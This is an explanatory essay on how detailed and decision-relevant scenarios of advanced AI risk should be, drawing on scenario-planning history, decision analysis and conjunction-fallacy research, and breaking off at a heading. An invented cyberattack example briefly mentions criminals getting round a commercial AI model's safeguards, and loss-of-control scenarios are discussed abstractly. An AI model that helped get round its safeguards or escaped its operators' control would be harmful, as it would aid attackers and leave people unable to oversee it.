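# How detailed and how decision-relevant should scenarios of advanced AI risk be?

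## What risk scenarios are and what "detail" means

A risk scenario describes one way events could lead to serious harm, or a future world in which such harm could arise. The catastrophes that worry people about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as humans losing control of a powerful AI system, have never happened, so there is no record from which to calculate the risk. Governments, companies and researchers write scenarios for this reason. These range from a single line to many pages, as in the month-by-month story *AI 2027*. Writers disagree about how detailed a scenario should be and how closely it should be tied to a particular decision, and they often treat the two as one question.

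*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) reports that scholars who study the future admit to confusion about what a scenario is, and traces the complaint back to 1991. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeats another scholar's verdict of "methodological chaos". In work on AI risk, most of the confusion comes from two different uses of the word "scenario".

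### A future world and a path to harm

In the first use, a scenario describes a future world so that people can test their plans against it. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five such worlds, so that a department can examine how its policy would fare in each. The office deliberately left UK government action out of all five because officials are supposed to supply it themselves. It also did not estimate how likely each world is.

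In the second use, a scenario is a harm pathway, a chain of events from a hazard, such as a dangerous AI capability, to a concrete harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the fullest account of what belongs in one. In their account, the writer should name the initial hazard and the conditions that must already hold, list the intermediate events in causal order, mark the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and state the final harm. The purpose is to let analysts estimate the likelihood and severity of the steps. Touzet and colleagues argue that without these estimates a scenario cannot support real trade-offs.

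A scenario that describes a future world leaves out the reader's own response, while one that describes a harm pathway must include the defences, because the probability of harm depends on them. The two kinds can be combined, because every harm pathway takes place in some future world. For example, a fraud that works when powerful AI models are free to download may fail when a few companies control access to them.

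### From Kahn and Shell to AI

Both uses are older than AI policy. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, the American defence research institute. Analysts there had tried to find the best option by weighing objectives and assigning probabilities to outcomes. Kahn doubted that this method would work for nuclear war, and in *On Thermonuclear War* he worked through how such a war might begin and what would follow. In a later book, he and a co-author described scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" that direct attention to causes and decision points. They wanted a scenario to show how a situation could come about step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

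Critics told Kahn that scenarios could lose touch with reality and become misleading, even dangerous. He replied that nobody should use a scenario as a prediction, that the complaint applied to particular scenarios rather than to the method, and that even an unrealistic scenario could help a discussion. This is a fair defence of the method, but it is less useful to someone who has commissioned a scenario and wants to know whether it is any good.

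The oil company Shell turned to scenarios after becoming disappointed with forecasting. Its planners had used a system called Unified Planning Machinery to forecast six years ahead, on the assumption that the world would go on much as before. When they tried looking as far as the year 2000, they began to doubt that the oil market would stay predictable. Pierre Wack, who became the best-known of Shell's scenario planners, recalls in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that large errors became more common from the early 1970s. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell brought Wack in to win the attention of its most senior executives, and he did so with plausible stories about how the world around the company might develop. His scenarios were closer to pictures of worlds than Kahn's, which had mostly described paths. Peter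 Schwartz, another former Shell planner, later advised building scenarios "inside-out", starting with a specific issue and working outwards to the forces that bear on it, rather than drawing up global futures first and looking for their relevance afterwards.

The harm pathway has a separate origin in safety engineering. In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick proposed describing a risk by what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Touzet and colleagues apply this scheme to AI, along with the diagrams that nuclear and aviation engineers use to lay out chains of failure.

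### Forecasts, threat models and risk categories

Unlike a forecast, a scenario is not by itself a claim about what will happen or how likely something is. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) gives a warning relevant to writing about AI: several forecasts under different assumptions, with oil at 20 dollars a barrel in one and 40 in the next, do not amount to a set of scenarios. Wack had used nearly the same example and called such scenarios "not helpful to decision makers", in a passage reproduced by the consultancy Rohrbeck Heger. They put numbers on an uncertainty that everyone could already see. Scenarios should also not be expected to come true. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques for companies that aim to build AI as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, found little evidence that the scenarios produced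 by scenario analysis actually occur.

Planners use scenarios under deep uncertainty, when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model of events. The Government Office for Science describes a more extreme condition, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data would not help. That description is too strong for some parts of AI risk, where more data would help. For example, a company can test its AI model to learn whether it finds flaws in software.

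Scenarios and forecasts also overlap in practice. When experts put probabilities on every step of a harm pathway, they produce a forecast based on a scenario. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI scenarios, treats the two as complements. A strategy rarely works in every scenario, so someone must judge whether the scenarios where it works are more likely than those where it fails. Scenarios therefore show which forecasts are worth making.

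Touzet and colleagues use "threat model" to mean a harm pathway that includes an adversary who intends the harm, so the term covers a criminal who uses AI to break into a network but not an AI system that fails by accident. Convergence Analysis, by contrast, applies the term to any pathway to an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone intends it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, uses "risk modelling" instead because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

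A risk category names a type of risk. The European code singles out four: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Categories help people check that they have forgotten nothing, but they describe no events, so nobody can test a plan against them or make estimates for individual steps.

### Who uses AI scenarios, and for which decisions

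Governments choose among policies that must last for years while AI changes. The Government Office for Science therefore recommends using its scenarios to stress-test policies and plan for contingencies.

AI developers face a narrower and more urgent choice about whether to go ahead with a model. Developers that sign the European Commission's code commit to writing scenarios for each serious risk they identify, estimating the risk, and going ahead with developing or releasing a model only if they find the risk acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

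The regulator then has to decide whether to accept that judgement, so a scenario is useful to it if an outsider can check the steps. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, including requests for information, access to models and recalls.

Researchers rarely make the final decision themselves. They choose which strategies to recommend and which questions deserve study, so they tend to consider a wider range of scenarios. Convergence Analysis, for example, wants scenarios that cover many combinations of technical and political conditions.

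### The parts of detail

Granularity is how finely a scenario or a scenario set (several scenarios built for use together) is specified. It has at least five parts: the number of steps, the precision of each step, the time resolution, the number of actors, and the number of scenarios in the set. People usually speak of "detail" as though all five increased or decreased together. An invented case about criminals who use AI for cyberattacks shows what happens when a writer increases all five at once.

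- **Coarse.** Criminals use AI to attack companies' computers, and the attacks cause large losses.
- **Medium.** A criminal group uses an AI model to write convincing false messages to a firm's staff. An employee gives away a password. The group enters the firm's network and locks its files. The firm stops trading for some weeks.
- **Fine.** Ten experienced criminals with a million euros spend four months on a company that supplies hospitals. In the first month they get round the safeguards of a commercial AI model. In the second they use it to write to forty employees; a mail filter stops most of the messages, but two people reply, and a second login check blocks one of the two break-ins. In the third month the group moves through the network without setting off an alarm and ruins the backups. In the fourth it locks the files, and eleven hospitals postpone operations for three weeks.

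The criminals in the fine version are based on an entry in the glossary of the European code, which describes one class of attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on an operation. The entry is meant to describe attackers who target the AI developer itself, but it shows how precisely one can describe an actor without telling a story.

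The fine version differs from the medium one in several ways at once, so it is easy to miss that a writer could have changed any of them alone. Each entry in the table below starts from the medium version.

| Part of granularity | Medium version | The same version with only that part made finer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Five: message, password, entry, locked files, lost trade | Seven: a mail filter fails after the message, and the backups fail after the files are locked |
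| Precision of each step | "A firm" stops for "some weeks" | A hospital supplier with 400 staff stops for three weeks |
| Time resolution | Steps in order, without dates | The same five steps, each with its month |
| Number of actors | One group, one employee, one firm | A second group takes over once the first has the password |
| Number of scenarios | One | A second, equally coarse, in which the group enters through a flaw in the firm's software |

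The number of scenarios grows fastest, because it multiplies. If a planner picks several uncertain factors and gives the first *k*₁ possible values, the second *k*₂, and so on, the number of combinations is *k*₁ × *k*₂ × … × *k*ₙ. Convergence Analysis works through two published cases. A study of European competition law used four factors with three values each and one with six, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, so the researchers examined one factor at a time instead. This can miss how one factor changes the effect of another. For example, slower AI progress may look preferable when one considers speed alone, but faster progress may look preferable if one assumes that making AI safe is easy. The other study had 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations, from which the researchers extracted four using expert surveys and a computer. A planner who wants complete coverage soon has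 too many scenarios to read.

None of this establishes how much detail is enough. The European code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an "appropriate" level of detail, so developers need a standard of their own.

### Decision relevance and the two criticisms

The obvious candidate is decision relevance, the degree to which a scenario, or a distinction between scenarios, could change which option a decision maker should choose. A distinction has value only if the best option differs between the scenarios it separates. Developers who sign the European code must test a model with at least as much skill in drawing out its abilities as the misusers in their scenario would have. Replacing the ten experienced criminals in the earlier example with one beginner could therefore change how a developer tests the model, and through that whether it releases the model. Whether forty or sixty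 employees received a message makes no difference to the developer. A health ministry may care very little who the criminals were and a great deal about whether hospitals have a second supplier. The same sentence can be relevant to one reader and irrelevant to another, so nobody can judge relevance from the text alone.

Critics complain that AI risk scenarios are written without regard to the decision at hand, and that they are implausibly detailed, since each added detail is one more thing that has to turn out true. These complaints are often made together, but a scenario can have either fault without the other. "Someone steals the model" is vague, with no thief, date or method, yet it could still settle whether a company should pay for better security before it trains the model. Wack describes the opposite case in the second of his two 1985 articles, where he recalls hearing a well-known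 futurist present six scenarios. Wack found them beautifully written, if complex, but admitted when the futurist pressed him that they were "impenetrable" and that managers would not know what to do with them.

The remedies can also conflict. The Government Office for Science kept its scenarios broad so that every department could use them, and it encourages policy teams to write more specific versions for their own fields. A health team that does this will add hospitals, suppliers and perhaps dates, which will make the scenario more relevant to its decisions but also give it more details that could turn out false.

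## Starting from the decision the scenario is meant to inform

A writer who wants a scenario to be relevant should identify the decision before inventing any events. That means knowing who will choose, which options they have, when they must choose, and what is at stake for them. "What should we do about dangerous AI?" is too vague to work with, but a writer could build a scenario around a specific question such as "Should the health ministry pay for a second supplier of hospital software in this year's budget?"

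The writer can then go through the distinctions the scenario might draw, such as the attackers' skill or the year of the attack, and merge any cases that call for the same option.

The deadline for the decision is easy to forget, but it rules out options that would take too long and limits what the decision maker can still find out. If nobody can learn before the deadline which of two futures is coming, the decision maker has to make the same choice for both, although the difference between them may be a reason to prefer an option that is easy to reverse.

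### A worked example

Suppose a regulator must decide by December how to treat the companies that run the most powerful AI models. It can do nothing, require audits by outside experts, or create a legal power to shut a model down in an emergency. Its advisers consider three possible futures: no serious incident occurs, outsiders misuse a model, or a company loses control of one. They agree on the probability of each and put all costs and harms on one scale, where higher is worse.

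| | No incident | Outsider misuse | Loss of control | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Audits | 1 | 9 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Emergency shutdown power | 2 | 18 | 6 | 4.0 |

Audits carry a loss of 1 even if nothing goes wrong. They help a good deal against misuse, because auditors can check how well a company guards its model from outsiders, but they do little about a model that its own operators cannot control. The shutdown power carries a loss of 2 even if nothing goes wrong, and it helps a good deal with an uncontrollable model but does little against misuse. The advisers calculate each option's expected loss by multiplying its loss in each future by the probability of that future and adding the results. For audits this gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 17 = 3.4, the lowest of the three, so the regulator should require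 audits.

### What a distinction is worth

The value of information is how much a decision maker's expected loss would fall if they learned it before choosing. Suppose the regulator could learn for certain whether an incident will happen, but not which kind. If none is coming, it does nothing and loses 0. If one is coming, misuse and loss of control are equally likely, so the average loss would be 20 from doing nothing, 13 from audits and 12 from the shutdown power. The regulator would pick the shutdown power, and its expected loss would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. Its expected loss without the information is 3.4, so the information is worth 3.4 − 2.4 = 1.0.

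If the regulator could also learn the type of incident, it would respond to misuse with audits and to loss of control with the shutdown power. Its expected loss would fall to 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5, a further gain of 0.9. A writer who distinguished only "incident" from "no incident" would miss nearly half of the possible benefit.

These values depend on what else the regulator knows. If it could ask only one yes-or-no question, it should ask whether a loss of control is coming, because a perfectly reliable answer would be worth 1.1. If the answer were yes, it would switch to the shutdown power, and if it were no, it would keep the audits. An equally reliable answer about misuse would be worth only 0.5. All these figures are upper limits, since nobody can be certain about the future. A test that gave the right answer about loss of control 80 per cent of the time, whether or not one was coming,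 would be worth 0.54, about half as much as a perfect test.

Now suppose a writer proposes splitting misuse into attacks by beginners and attacks by professionals, each with a probability of 0.05. Audits may work much better against beginners than against professionals, with losses of 2 and 16, but the average loss is still 9. If the shutdown power leads to a loss of 18 in both cases, the split has no value, because the regulator would choose audits whoever attacked.

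The split helps the regulator choose only if a different option is best against one type of attacker. Suppose the shutdown power costs 14 against professionals and 22 against beginners, which still averages 18. Knowing the type of attacker would then be worth 0.05 × (16 − 14) = 0.1. A split that doesn't change the choice might still help the advisers estimate the average loss of 9 more accurately, but they can do that in their working papers, and the regulator doesn't need to read about both attackers.

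### Decision thresholds

A decision threshold is a probability at which the best option changes. Hold misuse at 0.1 and call the probability of loss of control *q*, so that the probability of no incident is 0.9 − *q*. The expected losses are then:

- do nothing: 2 + 20*q*
- audits: 1.8 + 16*q*
- emergency shutdown power: 3.6 + 4*q*

Audits and the shutdown power are equally good when 1.8 + 16*q* = 3.6 + 4*q*, which gives *q* = 0.15. Audits are best when *q* is lower than that, and the shutdown power is best when it is higher. Doing nothing is never best, because it always costs more than audits.

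Two advisers who put *q* at 0.02 and 0.14 differ by a factor of seven, but they don't need to settle their disagreement because both should recommend audits. Two who put it at 0.14 and 0.16 should recommend different options even though their estimates are close. They don't need a long debate either, because choosing the wrong option this close to the threshold raises the expected loss by only 0.12.

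The same reasoning applies to "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity or do something comparably bad. The number matters to a policy maker only relative to the thresholds at which policy should change. If every plausible estimate lies between two neighbouring thresholds, a more precise estimate would not change which policy is best. It therefore makes sense to look for the thresholds first, and to break the question into finer parts only where a better answer might move the estimate across one.

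In the example, if the two kinds of incident are equally likely, the regulator should do nothing while their combined probability is below 0.125, require audits from there up to 0.5, and take the shutdown power above that. But the combined probability alone can be too little to decide on. If it stays at 0.2 but loss of control is three times as likely as misuse, the shutdown power becomes the best option, at 3.4 against 3.8 for audits. Two people with the same p(doom) may therefore have good reasons to want different policies if they expect doom to happen in different ways.

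### What the example assumes

The example is simple because it relies on many assumptions. The three futures cover every possibility and never overlap, so the regulator cannot face misuse and a loss of control in the same year. It chooses once and cannot combine audits with the shutdown power. The advisers have put money, deaths and political damage on one scale. The regulator also treats a 0.1 chance of losing 20 as no worse than a certain loss of 2, which many people would reject if 20 stood for an irreversible catastrophe.

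The most doubtful assumption is that the advisers know the probabilities. Under deep uncertainty they do not, and the answer may depend on which rule the regulator uses instead of an average. One such rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what an option loses in a given future and the least that any option would have lost there. The largest regret is 14 for doing nothing, 11 for audits and 9 for the shutdown power, so a regulator using this rule would choose the shutdown power. Robust decision making, a search for policies that do tolerably well across many futures, also avoids relying on agreed probabilities. Even so, the threshold can make the dispute more manageable, because it is easier to judge whether the probability of loss of control is above or below 0.15 than to estimate it exactly.

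The table also assumes that each option changes only the losses, not the probabilities. But audits might push companies to tighten their security, which would make misuse less likely. If audits halved the probability of misuse to 0.05, the expected loss with audits would fall from 3.4 to 3.0. The advisers would have to check that the loss of 9 did not already include this effect.

### Why decision makers neglect forecasts

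This last assumption resembles a criticism of forecasts in general. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. By AGI they mainly mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They argue that decision makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. A decision maker who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

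They would fix this by asking conditional questions, such as how AI progress would differ under different investment or diplomatic policies. The invented regulator would ask how likely misuse is with audits and without them, instead of how likely it is overall.

Conditional forecasts would still not settle the choice. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision makers who accept identical forecasts may choose differently because their aims, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. Suppose the regulator in the example had to hire its auditors abroad, and this added 1 to the loss from audits in every future. The expected loss from audits would then be 4.4, which would make them the worst option instead of the best, even though the probabilities had not changed.

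The report synthesises published work, and language models drafted most of its prose while the researchers directed and checked them. The researchers observe that decision makers have neglected forecasts, but they did not measure this. The case for conditional questions is stronger because it does not depend on how often people have ignored forecasts.

The report's treatment of dates shows that relevance is hard to judge without naming a decision. In a footnote, Sarma and colleagues call the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". Elsewhere they warn that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if AGI came very soon. The difference between 2027 and 2030 matters a great deal to a funder choosing between a testing laboratory that takes three years to build and a small team that could start next month.

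Scenario writers do better when they sort policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise inside government is useful whenever AGI arrives, while strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it arrives soon. A writer can therefore leave the arrival date vague in a scenario about government expertise, but not in one about strict near-term requirements.

The report also matches policies to the evidence that should prompt them. Security measures should take effect when a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, before its release. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, provided that the government has already built the means to deliver it. Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own. But they are wary of "trip wires" that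 would automatically set off a response, since AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable without dramatic changes in policy. A threshold such as 0.15 calls for the same caution, because it rests on estimates of loss that may look wrong by the time anyone crosses it.

*Infinite Potential*, an earlier RAND report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes exercises about the arrival of AGI in which one belief seems to have mattered to participants' choices. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual processes. This association does not prove the belief caused the recommendation, but anyone writing a scenario for such a group should decide whether the first to have AGI gains an advantage in it.

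### The same complaint about climate scenarios

Climate researchers faced this problem earlier. *Global-Change Scenarios* (Parson, Burkett and colleagues, 2007), written for the US government's Climate Change Science Program, reviewed four large scenario exercises. It defines a scenario as a description of potential future conditions "produced to inform decision-making under uncertainty", so a scenario that informs no decision has missed its purpose. The review found that most uses of scenarios in climate decisions had so far been fairly indirect.

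Parson (2008) explains why in *Useful Global-Change Scenarios*, a follow-up article that draws on the review team's collective judgement. Company planners usually know who will use their scenarios and can involve them in the work. People who write climate scenarios often do not know who the users are or which decisions they face. Most of these scenarios feed into official scientific assessments, which usually are not tied to a particular decision. Modellers then follow their habits and produce global emissions and temperature figures, which their models supply and scientific reviewers find familiar.

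Parson distinguishes three groups of decision makers, whose needs have little in common. A water system manager may need monthly rainfall for a single river basin. A government deciding how far to cut emissions needs to know what other countries will do. An investor in power stations worries less about the climate than about which climate policies will apply while the stations are running. Parson knew of no published scenarios that gave governments or investors this information.

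The groups also need different things left out. The water manager may want a scenario that includes the emission cuts governments will probably make. A government deciding on those cuts needs one that doesn't assume them. The UK's *AI Scenarios 2030* omitted UK government action for the same reason.

Scenario writers cannot bring all these people into one workshop, and if they invite only a few, the scenarios may lean towards those few people's views. Parson recommends that writers instead publish their full reasoning, including its weak points, so that users can revise the scenarios or add local details. He also wants them to publish probabilities. Some climate teams had declined to say even whether they thought emissions were more likely to fall in the middle of their range than at the ends. He thinks stating probabilities would also make it easier to include extreme cases, which often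 matter most to decision makers but were rarely covered in public scenarios.

Transparency is a good second best, but it leaves users to adapt the scenario themselves, and a small agency may lack the staff to do so. Parson therefore also wanted a network of organisations that would interpret the common scenarios for local users. Some AI scenarios do not need any of this, such as one a company writes before releasing a model, because the company knows who will read it and what the options are. A public story about the next ten years of AI has much the same problem as the climate scenarios.

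### When nobody knows the options yet

Defenders of exploratory scenarios reply that this asks too much too early, because people cannot start from their options before they know what those options are. The US climate review, *Global-Change Scenarios*, gives them some support. It says that the uncertainty that makes scenarios useful can extend to "the relevant set of choices and actors". Parson and colleagues also list benefits that require no specific decision, such as framing an agenda, shaking up habitual thinking and identifying who needs to take part. CFG's *The future of AI*, a think tank report, similarly presents its five scenarios as "jumping-off points" for planning.

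The worked example suggests that the defenders are partly right. A value-of-information calculation takes the list of options as given, so it leaves out the benefit of a scenario that suggests a new one. Suppose a workshop about loss of control leads the regulator to realise that auditors could also check whether each company can switch off its own model. If this reduced the loss from 17 to 12 in the loss-of-control future, at no extra cost, the expected loss under audits would fall by 0.5, to 2.9.

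The reply can also be tested. If an exploratory exercise helps people discover their options, they should finish it able to name an option, an actor or a question that they could not name at the start. The organisers can ask participants to write these down before and after, and compare. If nothing has changed, the exercise has failed by its own standard. A list of possible benefits or a think tank's statement of purpose is not evidence that an exercise has done this.

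The reply also gets weaker with time. Parson partly excused the climate scenarios because few decisions were on the agenda when researchers wrote them. He noted that by 2008 governments were proposing limits on emissions, and managers of water, forests and coasts saw a need to plan for climate change. He therefore thought it necessary to ask how well scenarios served those decisions. Officials already drafting a rule on AI audits are in a similar position, because they have options and need to know whether audits would work in the futures that worry them.

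### Proposals for tying AI scenarios to choices

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting" in 2022. It means asking what people should do if transformative AI (roughly, AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution) arrived soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. He applied it to a fictional company, Magma, which believes it can build such a system within a year, and has between six months and two years to make it safe before anyone else is likely to deploy one.

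This method gives the scenario a decision maker and a deadline, and the writer does not have to invent ten years of politics first. But the advice may fail if the world changes before the AI arrives. AI has changed a lot since 2022, so anyone using the method now should set the question in the present rather than reuse Karnofsky's answers.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort futures by the reason humanity survives, and argue that each reason calls for a different response.

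| Story | Why humanity survives | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity | Work on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful | Use AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Research on AI systems' goals, and cooperation with the systems, possibly including rights |
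| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Better tools for detecting and disabling them |

Two of these responses conflict. Someone who relies on oversight wants to prevent every accident, while someone who hopes for a ban may worry that preventing a moderate accident removes the shock that would have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which a safety technology saves a small city from an AI system in 2030, nobody acts because no disaster has happened, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They accept that the story does not show that any particular accident should be allowed, since preventing it also prevents the harm and may barely affect the chance of a ban.

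They think that how someone expects humanity to survive advanced AI bears on a current choice in regulation. People who expect a ban to save humanity may have reason to prefer rules that hold companies liable after an accident over rules that require a licence before release. These survival stories are one line long and contain no dates or named actors, but the differences between them could still change which law someone supports.

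The paper also uses the stories to estimate p(doom), by multiplying the probabilities that each source of safety fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. An imagined "alignment fan", who gives the four stories success probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. A "cultural plateau fan" gets 0.479. The two would favour different responses even if their totals matched.

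Cappelen and colleagues note, though, that the best strategy depends not only on how likely each story is but also on how much people can change that likelihood. Someone who expects a technical plateau might still put all their effort into oversight, since a plateau would protect humanity without their help.

The paper is weakest on who should act and when. Its decision maker is mostly humanity as a whole, and its time frame is a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "at least 5%", but do not explain what anyone should do at 5 per cent that they should not do at 2. A regulator could still use the four stories, but it would first have to work out which of its options each one supports.

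## How added detail changes a scenario's probability and readers' judgement

Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely to come true exactly as written, by an amount that depends on how the details are connected. However, added detail often makes the scenario seem more likely to readers.

### Chains of steps and alternative routes

The probability that several things all happen can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. Suppose a harm pathway has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the others happen. The probability of the whole chain is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With twenty such steps, it is about 0.12. A reader could therefore find every step believable and still have good reason to think the whole scenario unlikely.

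Although added detail makes a scenario less probable, the harm it describes is more probable when there are other routes to it. If there are thirty independent routes, each with a probability of 2 per cent, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent.

Steps in a real pathway are seldom independent. The general rule is to multiply conditional probabilities, where each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

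P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI companies are careless about safety, in which case each of the ten steps has a probability of 0.98. If the companies are careful, each step has a probability of 0.58. The overall probability of any one step is still 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.9, but the probability of the whole chain is 0.8 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.58¹⁰, which is about 0.65 instead of 0.35. If the first few steps happen, that is evidence that the companies are careless, which makes the remaining steps more likely.

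Dependence between steps can also make a chain less likely, for example if an early accident leads to rules that prevent the later steps. If ten steps each have a probability of 0.9, the whole chain can have any probability from 0 to 0.9, depending on how the steps are related.

A shared cause has the opposite effect on alternative routes. Suppose the thirty routes are open only if security is weak across the whole industry, which has a 10 per cent probability, and that each route then has a 20 per cent probability. Each route still has an overall probability of 2 per cent, but the probability that at least one occurs falls from 45 per cent to about 10 per cent. Assuming independence can therefore lead an analyst to overstate the risk from a list of routes, just as it can lead them to understate the risk from a chain of steps.

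One story can be very improbable even if the class of outcomes it belongs to is not. The most detailed version of the cyberattack scenario in the first section, with ten criminals, forty employees and eleven hospitals, will almost certainly never happen in exactly that form. But this is no reason to think hospitals are safe, because an attack on nine of them would be nearly as bad. Critics who use the conjunction fallacy against a detailed narrative, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did with *AI 2027*, have a good objection to treating the story as a forecast. To show that the harm itself is improbable, they would also have to show that the other routes to it are improbable, or that every route depends on the same improbable step.

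### Why a detailed story seems likely

People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave the standard demonstration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85 per cent chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

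The students seem to have judged each answer by how well it matched the description. When the researchers removed the description and called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the conjunction as less probable. Extra detail misled people when it fitted what they already had in mind.

A plausible cause can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. Fifty-eight per cent chose the second option. When the age belonged to an unrelated man, Mr G., the figure fell to 29 per cent. This is worrying for scenario writers, because in a good harm pathway each step causes the next.

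Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the pull of a few very high answers) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The estimate for a 30 per cent drop in American oil consumption also rose, from 0.22 to 0.36 per cent, when the question included a dramatic rise in oil prices.

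Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none contradicted themselves. The results also don't show which group was further from the truth. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a way for relations to break down that the other had overlooked. In that case, 0.14 per cent may have been too low, without 0.47 per cent being too high. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both errors. They also say that they designed their problems to produce mistakes, so their figures do not show how often people make them in ordinary work.

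Some of the later dispute is about whether participants took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent still rated the conjunction higher. They also asked doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms. On average, 91 per cent ranked a pair of symptoms above the less likely of the two. When the researchers asked 62 of the doctors how they had read the question, 60 said that the patient could have other symptoms too.

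A more serious objection comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who claims that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him, since asking about frequencies made the bias much weaker but did not eliminate it. They asked respondents what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of those respondents, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. When the questions asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25 per cent did.

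### Why people overlook what a list leaves out

Detail can also correct people's tendency to underestimate possibilities that nobody has mentioned. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this using a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with a final branch for "all other problems". Some students saw the full tree and others saw one with several branches missing. Everyone estimated how many failures out of 100 each visible branch caused.

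A later account by the same researchers, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, gives the average answers, shown here as percentages.

| Cause of failure | Full tree (93 people) | Three branches missing (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | Not shown |
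| Mischief | 5.1 | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 |

The people with the shorter tree should have put 46.8 per cent under "all other problems", because that branch included everything missing from the tree. They put 14 per cent there and gave most of the rest to the branches shown. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 22.7 per cent under "all other problems" when it should have put 61.1 per cent.

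Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average did little better. Those who saw a shortened tree gave "other" 21.5 per cent, while the answers of those who saw the full tree implied 44.1 per cent. In a second study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, again found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not fully correct for the missing branches.

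Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how much detail each branch contained, which had only a small effect. Splitting one branch into two had a larger effect, making people judge the problem that branch covered to be more important overall. Splitting "misuse of AI" into two entries on a risk register, while leaving "loss of control" as one, may therefore make misuse look more important without adding any evidence about it.

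### Support theory

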